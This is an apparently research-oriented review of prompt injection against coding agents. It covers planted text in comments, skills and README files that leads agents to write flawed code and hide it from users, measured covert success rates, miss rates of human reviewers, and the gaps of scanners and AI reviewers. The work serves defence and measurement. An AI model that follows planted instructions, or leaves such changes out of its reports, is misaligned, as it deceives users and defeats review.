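In the Pillar and NVIDIA tests, the assistants were silent under orders, which says little about what they report when left to themselves.

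Assistants also leave changes out of their reports without being told to. A model may treat a change as a normal part of the task, or drop it from a short summary. It may also fail to report a missing check because it did not detect the omission. A project's style rules can add to the problem. Drupal, a system for building websites, has an AGENTS.md file that limits the text an assistant publishes to 180 words. The limit is sensible for busy maintainers, but it leaves less room to mention a change that looks minor.

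The best evidence that agents can stay silent about an unwanted action without being told to comes from agents that do office work. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, examined 2,087 successful attacks on agents that handled banking, travel, messaging and similar tasks. The agent's final reply revealed the unwanted action or its effects in some attacks, which the paper calls overt, but not in others, which it calls covert. The attacks were of four existing types, and the paper's descriptions of them don't mention any instruction to stay silent.

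For coding agents, the closest evidence is Bagmar and Saraf's tests with vulnerable package versions, which included no planted instruction to stay silent. Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability nearly twice as often in Claude Code as in Copilot, which suggests that the harness affects what the agent tells the user. The other agents never named it, but they weren't necessarily concealing it, since they may not have known about it.

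### The same model writes the code and the description

A reviewer usually starts with the pull request description. If a coding agent wrote both the code and the description, the planted text was still in the model's context when it wrote the description. The same text that led the model to write flawed code can also lead it to misdescribe that code, so the description is a poor check on the code.

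Adding more places for disclosure helps less than it seems to, because a single planted instruction can keep the assistant silent in all of them. Suppose an assistant leaves its addition out of the chat half the time, and does the same in the commit message and the pull request description. If these omissions were independent, all three would leave it out in 12.5% of cases. If one instruction causes them all, the figure could be as high as 50%.

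The diff is more dependable than the assistant's own account. The version control system produces it by comparing files, so an instruction to the model can't keep an added line out of it. But the model still writes the code comments that appear in the diff, and in NVIDIA's test one of them was addressed to the next AI tool to read the code.

A team could have a separate model write the description from the diff alone. This should help as long as that model doesn't also read the planted text. If the text is in the project's instruction file, an agent that reviews changes in the same project may load the file too. For example, the AGENTS.md of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, contains build instructions for agents that write code and a separate section for agents that review pull requests. Anyone who could alter that file could try to influence both kinds of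 agent.

### NetworkManager and systemd ask agents to identify themselves

Some maintainers use instruction files to get AI agents to disclose their involvement. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes an example from NetworkManager, which manages network connections on Linux. The project added a line to its AGENTS.md that tells agents to include the word "biblioklept" (a book thief) in commit messages, merge request descriptions and review replies. Almost nobody would use that word when discussing network software, so the project's automated checks can search for it.

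In a release candidate for version 262, systemd requires any agent that modifies source code to add a note at the top of the project's README. A person is supposed to delete the note by hand after reviewing the change. If it is still there when the pull request arrives, the contributor probably didn't read the change. An earlier version of systemd's file already had a section on disclosing AI contributions, but it relied on the contributor or the agent to be open about them.

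These aren't planted instructions, because the maintainers own the files and mean no harm. But they rely on the same mechanism as an order not to tell the user what the assistant added. NetworkManager's line is meant to change the text a reviewer reads by adding a word, whereas an attacker's would be meant to leave out a fact.

Churchill goes too far in concluding that both markers work because an agent does exactly what its instruction file says. Neither project appears to have published a count of marked submissions, and calculating a compliance rate would also require the number of submissions that agents wrote. A submission may lack the marker because a person wrote it, the agent ignored the file, or the contributor removed the marker before submitting.

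In *doc* (2025), a Bitcoin Core discussion about adding an AGENTS.md, the developer maflcko considers contributors who want to hide their use of AI but don't read their own commit messages. He argues that if a tag exposes them, the mistake is theirs. Such tags therefore mainly catch people who submit text they haven't read, and those people would also be unlikely to notice if an agent left something out of its description.

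A small test for the Linux kernel gives more direct evidence that instruction files influence commit messages. According to Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents*, kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed an AGENTS.md that mostly just links to the kernel's README, which leads to the rules for coding assistants. Without the file, one agent signed off a patch on the user's behalf, which it shouldn't have done, and credited itself in a non-standard way. Another didn't credit itself. With the file, both followed the kernel's rules.

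With only two agents and no stated number of runs, the test can't provide a rate. The requests were also harmless, and a model that adds a credit line might still refuse to hide a missing permission check from its user.

An instruction file can also set different rules for different places. Drupal's file calls for a disclosure line in published text but forbids the assistant from adding it to source files or the working chat. This is reasonable because the developer in the chat already knows they are using an assistant. But researchers can't assume that a disclosure in one place will also appear in the others.

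The Apache Software Foundation recommends rules that bar the agent from publishing until a named person approves. It argues that telling a human to review doesn't stop an agent from posting, whereas "Telling the agent not to post does." But a rule in an instruction file is only text in the model's context, and a planted instruction in the same file could contradict it. Denying the agent permission to post would be more reliable.

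### A competition in which attacks had to stay hidden

The largest measurement of concealment comes from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran with several AI companies and government institutes. In its main rounds, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios prepared for the competition, 15 involved coding agents working in software projects that had text planted in places such as comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions.

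In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as a success. A program first confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action, which in the coding scenarios meant running a particular command or changing the expected files. A language model then scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the response had to score above 7 on each. One criterion was always that the response didn't reveal the attack. Seven scenarios used only the program, so successes in those scenarios weren't checked for concealment.

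In coding, 2.51% of attempts succeeded, compared with 4.82% for agents that call other tools and 3.13% for agents that operate a computer screen. Coding rates for individual models appear only as bars in a chart, but upper limits for two models can be worked out from the printed figures. Claude Opus 4.5's overall rate was 0.5%, and its rates in the other two settings were higher than that, so its coding rate must have been below about 0.5%. By the same reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's coding rate was below about 8.5%.

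Dziemian and colleagues also report how often the models passed both checks. The paper doesn't clearly define the denominator, but it seems to be the runs in which the agent took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of runs, and its reported rate for passing both checks was about 53%. Multiplying the two gives about 8.5%, which matches its overall success rate.

| Model | Successful attacks, all attempts | Passed both checks, apparently as a share of harmful runs |
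|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% |

The models in this table that were harder to attack also hid the attack less often, but this pattern doesn't hold in general. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to attack than Nova 1 Premier, yet it passed both checks more often (37.8% compared with 33.2%). A model with a low compliance rate may therefore still hide the attacks that succeed.

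Subtracting these percentages from 100 doesn't give a disclosure rate, because they combine all three kinds of agent and the scoring doesn't separate silence from disclosure. In one coding scenario, an agent could score well by telling the user that it had run a clean-up step recommended in the project's build file. That reply names the action and its source but presents them as harmless. An agent that ran the same command without justifying it would have failed that criterion, so complete silence could count against the attacker.

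Participants chose which attempts to have scored, which could also have inflated the rates. They saw the agent's reply first and had little reason to submit an attempt if the reply revealed the attack. If the percentages cover only scored attempts, they leave out many of the replies that revealed the attack most openly.

The competition doesn't isolate the effect of ordering silence either. A language model labelled the tactics in each attempt and found an order to act silently in about 44% of them. Those attempts succeeded 3.0% of the time, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts. The order may have made some responses disclose less but also made some models more likely to recognise the attack, with the two effects cancelling out. Participants also chose when to use the order and may have saved it for harder scenarios.

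The success rates don't measure everyday risk. Attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly what action they had to cause, which often isn't true of real attackers. The organisers had also switched off the companies' extra safety filters and, on most models, extended reasoning. When they later reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, so rates for one generation of a model may not hold for the next.

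### An experiment that would measure disclosure

No published study appears to report how often coding assistants tell users about flawed code that a planted instruction caused. Measuring this would require three versions of each task, identical except for the planted text. The first would have no planted text, the second would have an instruction that leads to a flaw, and the third would have the same instruction plus an order not to tell the user.

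The runs should use complete products and end with an actual pull request, because a harness may use a separate model to write the description. Scorers who don't know which version they are reading would examine the chat reply, code comments, commit message and pull request description separately. For each, they would record whether the assistant named the change and its source, listed it as routine, or left it out. If the agent never opened a pull request, they should record the description as missing, not as one that left out the change.

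Lee and colleagues' division into overt and covert successes suits the main calculation:

compliance rate = overt rate + covert rate

All three are shares of all runs, so the share of compliant runs in which the model hides the change is the covert rate divided by the compliance rate. The experiment's results should include both this share and the covert rate, because an order to stay silent could also change how often the model complies. Suppose each version has 200 runs. Without the order, the model complies in 120 runs and hides the change in 60 of them. With the order, it complies in only 90 but hides the change in 81. The share of compliant runs with a hidden change rises from 50% to 90%, while the covert rate rises only from 30% to 40.5%.

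The version without planted text matters most when the flaw is a missing check. A model that leaves out an ownership check by mistake, without any planted instruction, won't mention it, and some of the unreported omissions in the other versions will have the same cause. An added script or package is easier to score because the assistant had to write it and a scorer can search for its name.

The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. It would need roughly 90 compliant runs in each of the two versions with planted text to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of compliant runs where the assistant doesn't tell the user what it added, at the usual 5% significance level. Getting 90 compliant runs from a model that complies only 2% of the time would take about 4,500 attempts per version, so the experiment would need the fewest attempts on the models that are easiest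 to mislead.

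## Studies of human reviewers

No published study appears to measure how often reviewers catch flaws that planted instructions have caused in real pull requests. Such a study would be difficult to run because researchers would have to send flawed code to unsuspecting maintainers, who might ship it. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory studies with students, developers and code reviewers, and from records of pull requests that AI agents wrote without any known attack.

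### Altered ChatGPT settings and a malicious browser extension

In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to write two short Python programs with ChatGPT. One program had to store website comments in a database and show the latest five, and the other had to encrypt and decrypt text. Fourteen participants were master's or doctoral students and seven were bachelor's students. The task descriptions didn't mention security or review, and participants had no time limit. The experiment ran from November 2024 to May 2025, when ChatGPT used the now outdated GPT-4o.

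The researchers planted an instruction in eight participants' Custom Instructions, a ChatGPT setting that adds stored text to every prompt. No one else in the studies here handled code shaped by a planted instruction. A real attacker would need access to the victim's account, but as of June 2025 ChatGPT didn't alert users when the setting changed.

The other 13 participants used a browser with a malicious extension. The extension left ChatGPT's answer on the page unchanged, but when a participant pressed the copy button, it could put a flawed version of the code on the clipboard. A different model, on the researchers' server, wrote the flawed version. Even a careful reading of ChatGPT's answer would therefore not reveal the flaw.

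According to the paper, 7 of the 8 people with altered settings and 10 of the 13 with the extension did not notice the flaws. Together that is 17 of 21, or 81%. The sample is so small that the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for a proportion *p* measured in *n* people:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 17/21, *n* = 21 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval is about 60–92%. This interval accounts only for chance variation, and pooling the groups treats two very different attacks as one.

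The researchers counted participants as not noticing the attack if the code they submitted still contained both flaws. But the four who submitted clean code hadn't necessarily noticed the attack either. One typed in ChatGPT's answer by hand, so the extension couldn't replace it. Another saw the wrong code appear when pasting but assumed that the previous participant had left it on the clipboard. The researchers attributed the other two cases to shortcomings in the attack's design. None of the 21 participants reported recognising an attack.

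The 81% figure excludes a pilot study in which some people caught the attack. The researchers left out the pilot's 22 participants because the earlier version of the extension they had tried often failed. The researchers classed four of the 22 as resilient. One compared the pasted code with the code on the page and found that they differed, and another spotted the SQL injection flaw and asked ChatGPT to avoid it. Excluding the pilot is reasonable, but it removes the clearest examples of detection. Across the whole study, 19 people were classed as victims and four as resilient, so about 17% of those 23 caught the attack.

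The study had no comparison group without an attack, so some participants might have submitted flawed code anyway. This was probably uncommon, because in the researchers' own tests ChatGPT produced these types of flaw only when an instruction led it to. In some of those tests, ChatGPT wrote the flawed code but warned about it in the accompanying text. The researchers counted these cases as failures and reworked the instruction, so participants probably saw no clear warning, though a less careful attacker might leave one in.

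Participants who said they had considered that ChatGPT's output might be malicious submitted fewer flaws (a correlation of −0.44, *p* = 0.04). This is weak evidence that awareness helps, because the paper reports nine such correlations and one could easily reach this level by chance. Participants also answered the question after the task, so noticing something odd may have made them suspicious, rather than suspicion helping them notice it.

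These findings concern the developer who asks for the code, but in many projects a colleague would still have to approve it. The participants were also writing practice programs that nobody would use, so they had little reason to check for flaws.

### Professional developers with a poisoned assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 30 professional developers, including a group who worked without an assistant. The developers came from three software companies and had an average of ten years' programming experience. Twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity. The researchers asked them to write code that encrypted social security numbers, looked up records in a database and found the internet address for a domain name. They didn't tell the developers what the study was about, or that the assistants were poisoned.

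In one study of 30 developers, researchers poisoned an AI model's training data so that it suggested insecure code whenever a request contained certain terms. There was therefore no planted instruction for anyone to find. Ten developers used a chat-style tool that wrote code from a description, ten used a completion tool that suggested code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool.

The table gives the share of developers whose code had each flaw. The figure in brackets is the share who got the flaw from a poisoned suggestion.

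| Flaw | Chat-style tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Developers with the chat-style tool therefore accepted poisoned code in 70–90% of instances. (The two encryption figures for the group without a tool cover nine people, because one didn't complete that task.)

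Nine of the ten developers with the poisoned chat-style tool wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, as did nine of the ten without a tool. The other three flaws were 50 to 69 percentage points more common with the chat-style tool than without a tool. No group had an unpoisoned assistant, so part of that difference may come from using an assistant at all.

Most users of the completion tool began by searching the web, and the tool made no suggestions when they pasted in complete code, so its lower rates don't show that its users were better at spotting bad suggestions. In the group without a tool, secure code also often had little to do with vigilance. Several developers copied a secure encryption mode from examples on the web, and eight avoided command injection because they didn't change a safe default setting.

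Security experience did not consistently help developers reject poisoned code. With the chat-style tool, the four security specialists accepted it in 11 of 16 instances, compared with 22 of 24 for the six other developers. With the completion tool, the specialists did worse, accepting it in 9 of 16 instances, compared with 4 of 24 for the others. With so few participants, neither difference means much.

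The interviews help explain why the specialists did no better. Most knew about the security problems in general but were unfamiliar with good cryptographic practice, and said they had concentrated on getting the code to work in the time available. One tried to generate a random key, ran into errors and accepted the tool's fixed key. Four of the ten people who used the chat-style tool weren't confident they understood their code and mainly checked that it did what the task required.

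This study also differs from the pull request case. The developers were adding short suggestions to their own code while trying to finish a task, whereas a reviewer's job is to look for problems in a completed change.

### Code reviewers and missing input validation

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, had 146 people each review one Java change of about 140 lines, shown as a diff. They recruited participants through developer forums, social media and their own contacts, and 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience. The researchers told participants the study was about ways to improve code review, and didn't mention security.

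The code change managed employees' holidays and contained one of two input validation flaws, assigned at random. One version put an employee's ID straight into a database query, a pattern that textbooks use to explain SQL injection. The other version, which did not resemble a well-known attack, accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one.

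After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming it. They asked anyone who had not found it to look again.

| Result | Visible attack pattern (80 people) | No visible pattern (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Still missed | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

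(The paper's text gives 18% for first-review detection without a visible pattern, but its own counts give 21%.)

The miss rate in an ordinary review was therefore 35% with the visible pattern and 79% without it. The 79% figure is probably the better guide to how often reviewers would overlook a missing permission check, which also has no visible pattern. They might overlook one even more often, because the diff in this experiment contained everything they needed, which may not be the case for a missing check.

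Inattention alone doesn't explain why people missed the unchecked number. The researchers had also put an ordinary bug in the change, and 37 of the 66 people in that group (56%) found it. Some participants who missed the vulnerability even after the warning said they had mistaken this bug for it.

The warning helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL flaw, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. Most of those 13 said they had needed a reminder to think about security. A reminder therefore seems to work best for flaws that the reviewer already knows how to recognise. The warning would probably help less in practice, because a team can usually tell its reviewers only that a change might contain a vulnerability.

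A quiz in the survey by Oh and colleagues also suggests that people often miss a flaw even when told to look for one. The researchers asked 238 people, mostly computer science students, to identify the vulnerable lines in two pieces of code. About 41% found the flaw in key management, 18% found the one in encryption, and 8% found both.

Ryu and colleagues argue that checking code for deliberate flaws requires more knowledge than writing secure code. A developer can write a safe database query by following one recommended method, but a reviewer has to recognise every unsafe alternative. The gap between the two flaws in the review experiment fits this argument, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

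Braz and colleagues inserted the flaws themselves, without an AI assistant. Their reviewers didn't know the project and wouldn't suffer if the code failed, which could have made them less careful than a real maintainer. But the researchers excluded people who skipped or skimmed the first review, and real projects have reviewers who skim. The change was also short. These differences make it hard to tell whether a typical reviewer of an agent's pull request would do better or worse.

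### Reading the planted text itself

A person can also stop the attack before any code is written by noticing the planted text. Kao and colleagues tested whether people would notice it in README files. They had altered the files in the same way as those that made their main agent leak private data in up to about 85% of tests. They gave three files each to 15 people aged 23 to 30 from a European university, mostly graduate students in technical subjects. They asked the participants to identify sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing, and did not mention security.

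None of the 15 reviewers identified the planted instructions as suspicious. Of the 45 reviews, 24 contained no comment suggesting anything abnormal and 18 criticised only grammar or wording. The other three contained a vague concern about the content but did not identify the planted text.

These reviewers checked the instruction and didn't review the resulting code. Their result therefore concerns whether planted text gets past people who read the same files as the assistant, not how often reviewers miss flawed code. Readers might also react differently to bad coding advice than to the instruction tested here.

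A result of zero out of 15 doesn't mean that people never notice. When nobody succeeds, the upper end of the Wilson interval simplifies to:

*z*²/(*n* + *z*²) = 3.84/18.84 ≈ 20%

The result is therefore compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 20%. Using all 45 reviews would lower the limit to about 8%, but each person did three, so the reviews aren't independent.

Kao and colleagues call the planted text undetectable by people under natural conditions, which is too strong a claim for such a small study. The clarity task may resemble how people read a README when they first come across a project. But a maintainer reviewing a change to an instruction file has an easier job, because the diff marks the new lines and the maintainer has to decide whether they belong there. Someone looking for security problems might also do better, and Kao and colleagues list such a test as future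 work.

### AI-written security pull requests in real projects

Studies of real pull requests avoid the artificial setting of a laboratory. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, collected 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents made to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 675 related to security. The projects had merged 354 (52%), closed 219 without merging (32%) and left 102 open (15%).

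The researchers then ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for risky patterns, on each project before and after the proposed change. In 104 of the 675 pull requests (15%), the change introduced at least one new alert. Inefficient text-matching patterns, which an attacker can use to slow a program down, accounted for 36% of the alerts. Command injection accounted for 13% and path traversal for 10%.

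The paper gives the share of pull requests with alerts for each agent and outcome, from which the totals can be worked out.

| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new alert |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

Merged pull requests had new alerts about as often as rejected ones. Of the pull requests that projects had decided on, they merged 51 of the 80 with alerts (64%) and 303 of the 493 without (61%). The weaknesses behind the alerts therefore seem to have had little influence on most decisions. There may be exceptions, since the pull request with the most alerts (109) was rejected.

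The 64% can't be read as the share of flaws that reviewers missed, because some alerts are probably false alarms and reviewers may have noticed real weaknesses but judged them harmless. Reviewers may also have merged some code without reading it closely. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer found a flaw, since Rabbi and colleagues found that rejections often resulted from inactivity or missing tests.

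The study also compared outcomes with the quality of commit messages. Of the commits whose messages explained both what had changed and why, 46% belonged to merged pull requests, compared with 58% of those with less informative messages. The agents differed in both message quality and merge rate, so this doesn't mean that poor messages help. Codex, for example, had the highest share of poor messages and the highest merge rate. But there is no sign that a clear explanation was enough to win approval, which is mildly reassuring because planted text can influence how an agent describes its own changes.

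None of these pull requests is known to involve a planted instruction, but the analysis would not reveal one, because a scanner alert does not show why the agent wrote the code.

### Review workload

Reviewers with too much to read might miss more flaws, and coding agents have given them a lot more to read. The collection that Rabbi and colleagues used contained more than 456,000 agent-written pull requests by August 2025. They studied 33,596 of these, nearly all from that year, across 2,807 projects, or about 12 per project in seven months. This average doesn't show how many pull requests the busiest projects received, or how many people were available to review them.

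Projects with more open pull requests were less likely to merge a security-related one from an agent. If the researchers used natural logarithms in their model, the odds of a merge were about 13% lower for each doubling of the number of open pull requests. That number was not clearly related to how long a decision took. These results aren't evidence that overloaded maintainers were approving everything to clear the queue. They aren't evidence of more careful reading either, because a busy maintainer may close or ignore pull requests, flawed or not.

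The laboratory studies give mixed evidence on practice and time pressure. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the vulnerability, perhaps because they had more practice. In the study by Oh and colleagues, some developers blamed a lack of time for their insecure code. But in the study by Ryu and colleagues, participants had unlimited time and most still submitted both flaws. More time may not help much if people don't use it to look for security problems.

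None of these studies varied the number or length of the changes that each person reviewed. They therefore can't show how much the miss rate would rise if a maintainer had to review ten agent-written pull requests a day instead of two.

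## How well automated checks catch the flaws

An automated check can look for the flaw in the code an assistant has written, or for the planted instruction in the files the assistant reads. A code check doesn't depend on why a flaw is there, so it can also catch ordinary mistakes. A check for planted instructions can stop the attack before it affects any code. Each kind of check needs its own miss rate, because a scanner that recognises hostile text may be no use for finding a weak permission check in code.

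### Three screens for code from planted comments

Munir and colleagues tested whether a quick scan could block flawed code before it reached the developer. They used three of the five tools they had used to count flawed programs: Bandit, the taint analyser and the small language model Phi-3. For the test, they pooled the flawed Flask programs that all ten models had written in response to planted comments.

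| Screen | Missed, judged by all five tools | Missed, judged without the screen itself |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Taint analyser | 67.9% | 68.6% |
| Phi-3 | 29.0% | 32.1% |
| All three together | 21.6% | 25.5% |

The middle column slightly favours each screen, because anything the screen flags counts as flawed. The last column removes that advantage, and the results barely change.

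Phi-3, the strongest single screen, missed 32.1% of the flawed programs. If the models write 1,000 programs and 850 are flawed, which is close to the rate in the experiment, a screen with that miss rate lets about 273 flawed programs through. If it raises no false alarms, the 150 sound programs also pass, so about 65% of the programs that pass are flawed. Where nobody has planted anything and only 50 programs in 1,000 are flawed, the same screen would let about 16 through, under 2% of those that pass. A clean scan is therefore much less reassuring during an attack, and the developer doesn't know when an attack is happening.

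The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the individual screens. On the ordinary Python tasks, all five tools together flagged at most 5.1% of any model's programs, so no single screen could have flagged more at the same severity threshold. Secure Flask programs that handle the same visitor input would be a harder test.

Nobody checked by hand which programs were really flawed, so the miss rates could be too low or too high. A flaw that all five tools overlooked doesn't count as a miss. The 21.6% that passed all three screens were flagged only by the hand-written patterns or the search for passwords and keys, and some of those flags may be mistaken.

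### Why a missing check is hard to match

Bandit and similar scanners look for risky code patterns, such as a system command built from a visitor's input. An invoice page that lacks its ownership check contains only an ordinary database lookup, which may be well written. To report the missing check, a tool would need the information that each invoice belongs to one customer. A rule that flagged every lookup without a check beside it would flag nearly every page in an application that verifies permissions centrally.

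Taint analysis can find some missing checks. If a file name passes without validation from a web request to a call that opens a file, the analyser can report the whole path. This works because the path ends in a recognisably sensitive operation. But fetching a user's own invoice and fetching someone else's use the same operation, so the analyser can't tell them apart.

Rabbi and colleagues counted Semgrep alerts in AI-written pull requests, and those alerts were for flaws that a pattern can describe, such as command injection. The scan can't show whether missing permission checks were rare in those pull requests or whether Semgrep couldn't detect them.

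A team can write its own rule, such as requiring every invoice page to call the project's ownership check. An automated test is often better because it checks what the page does, however the code is written. The test logs in as one customer, requests another customer's invoice and fails if the invoice appears. But somebody has to think of the test, and if the agent writes the tests as well as the page, the planted instruction could affect both.

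### Scanners and modified skills

Liu and colleagues ran eight scanning set-ups on five skills that they had modified to recommend an attacker's package.

| Type of check | Tool | Result on the five skills |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Cisco Skill Scanner | Flagged none |
| Static analysis | SkillRisk | Flagged none |
| Static analysis | SkillCheck (Repello AI) | Rated all five low risk |
| Model-based audit | Snyk Agent Red Teaming | Flagged all five |
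| Model-based audit | Cisco Skill Scanner with GPT-4.1 | Flagged none |
| Model-based audit | SkillCheck (Mondoo) | Flagged none |
| Model-based audit | SkillProbe | Flagged none |
| Sandbox | SandyClaw | Flagged all five |

The sandbox runs the skill in isolation and records its behaviour, such as network requests and file changes. It also uses a language model, so something other than the recorded behaviour may have led it to flag the skills.

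These 40 verdicts are closer to one test per tool than five, because the same method produced all five skills and each tool gave the same verdict on all of them. The comparison included no harmless skills, so a tool that flags everything would have had a perfect score. When the researchers tested a revised version of one skill, Snyk's tool raised no issue and SandyClaw rated it suspicious rather than malicious. The revised skill steered the model less often than the original, but still did so in most responses.

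The evaluation in *SkillGate* includes 1,500 harmless skills from public repositories and 150 malicious ones that researchers made by hand. SkillGate first searches a skill for 530 suspicious patterns. If it finds none, the skill passes. Otherwise, a language model reads the text around the matches and decides whether the skill passes.

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
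|---|---|---|
| SkillGate | 23.1% | 1.1% |
| SkillGate's patterns alone | 10.0% | 27.1% |
| SkillGate's language model alone, reading whole files | 19.6% | 1.8% |
| ClawVet | 10.7% | 50.4% |
| Cisco scanner, medium severity or above | 52.7% | 17.4% |
| Cisco scanner with a language model | 82.0% | 0.7% |

ClawVet missed few malicious skills but flagged half of the harmless ones, which would make it almost unusable. The Cisco scanner with a language model had the fewest false alarms, mainly because it flagged almost nothing. SkillGate had the best balance here between missed malicious skills and false alarms, although its false alarms varied from 7 to 24 across three runs on the same files.

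About seven in eight of SkillGate's warnings were correct, but 9.1% of the skills in the test were malicious. If only 10 in 10,000 skills were malicious, SkillGate would catch about 8 and wrongly flag about 113. Roughly one warning in 16 would then be correct, and developers might reasonably start to ignore the warnings.

The test also assumes that the attacker doesn't know SkillGate is in use. Its eight attack categories are mostly commands, scripts and hidden data, so the 23.1% miss rate is a poor guide to how often SkillGate would miss skills that give bad coding advice. The sandbox result has a similar limit, because an agent can leave out an ownership check without contacting an unfamiliar server or reading a secret file.

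### Screening README files

Kao and colleagues tested 12 rule-based scanners and six language models on three types of README file: harmless ones, ones with a planted instruction to leak data, and ones that linked to such an instruction.

Eight of the scanners detected none of the planted instructions. Three others flagged 90–100% of the files with planted text, but also 70–90% of the harmless ones. The last, a scanner designed to detect prompt injection, flagged 30% of every type of file, so a warning didn't indicate whether a file contained planted text.

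The language models did better. Each received the file with a short request to say whether it was safe and why.

| Model | Harmless files flagged | Missed, text in the README | Missed, text behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| o3 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 100% | 100% |

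Kao and colleagues conclude that neither scanners nor language models are reliable without an unacceptable number of false alarms. That is fair for the scanners, but GPT-4o and o3 caught 90% of the instructions in the README itself with no false alarms, which is a good result for such a simple prompt. No model did well on linked text, but that may be only because the models judged the README without seeing the linked page. If so, checking each file as the agent opens it should help.

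The samples were probably very small. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten files of each type. With ten files, catching 90% is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%, and zero false alarms with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 28%. The models are also old, and the planted text was an instruction to leak data. A model that flags an instruction to upload a private file might miss advice to simplify permission checks.

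### AI reviewers on real vulnerable changes

AI systems that review pull requests can look beyond fixed patterns, because they can read the rest of the project and reason about what the code should do. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on SecPRBench, a set of 265 real code changes that each introduced a vulnerability found later. The changes come from nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL.

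Each agent received the diff, the commit message and the project's code, with instructions to look for security problems. It got credit only if it explained the actual cause of the vulnerability. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, judged the explanations. A second model agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts on reports that contained findings.

| Model | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 21.9% |
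| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 44.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 67.5% |

The differences among the top four are small enough to be due to chance. A developer who read only the first finding in each report would have done worse, since that finding was correct in about 45–58% of tasks even for these four.

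The scoring may make the reviewers look worse than they would be in practice. In 68% of the misses, the reviewer raised a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A maintainer who investigated such a warning might find the real flaw, but might equally fix the wrong thing or dismiss the warning.

In other respects the test made detection easier, because every change contained a vulnerability and the agents knew they were looking for one. The study also gives no false-alarm rate. When the agents reviewed versions with the vulnerability repaired, more than nine in ten of the reports with any findings still pointed to a file connected with it. Some of those findings may be real problems of another kind, so they can't all count as false alarms.

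For missing permission checks, the results by type of flaw are more useful than the overall rates. On average, the agents found 73.1% of memory-safety flaws but only 51.5% of logic errors, which are more similar to missing permission checks. They also found 69.6% of vulnerabilities whose cause lay in one file, but only 38.5% of those whose cause was spread over five or more. That gap matters because permission checks often depend on code in other files. However, these were accidental flaws in systems software, so the rates could be quite different for a customer portal written in Python.

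Specialised security harnesses had mixed effects. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the cost.

Researchers have also shown that an attacker can mislead AI reviewers, so detection rates for accidental flaws may be too high for planted ones.

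### Do several checks miss the same flaws?

The argument for layered checks is that a flaw has to get past all of them. If two checks miss a share *m*₁ and *m*₂ of flaws, the share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Two checks that each miss 30% of flaws would together miss 9% if their misses were unrelated. If the correlation between their misses were 0.5, they would together miss 19.5%. If they always missed the same flaws, the second check would add nothing.

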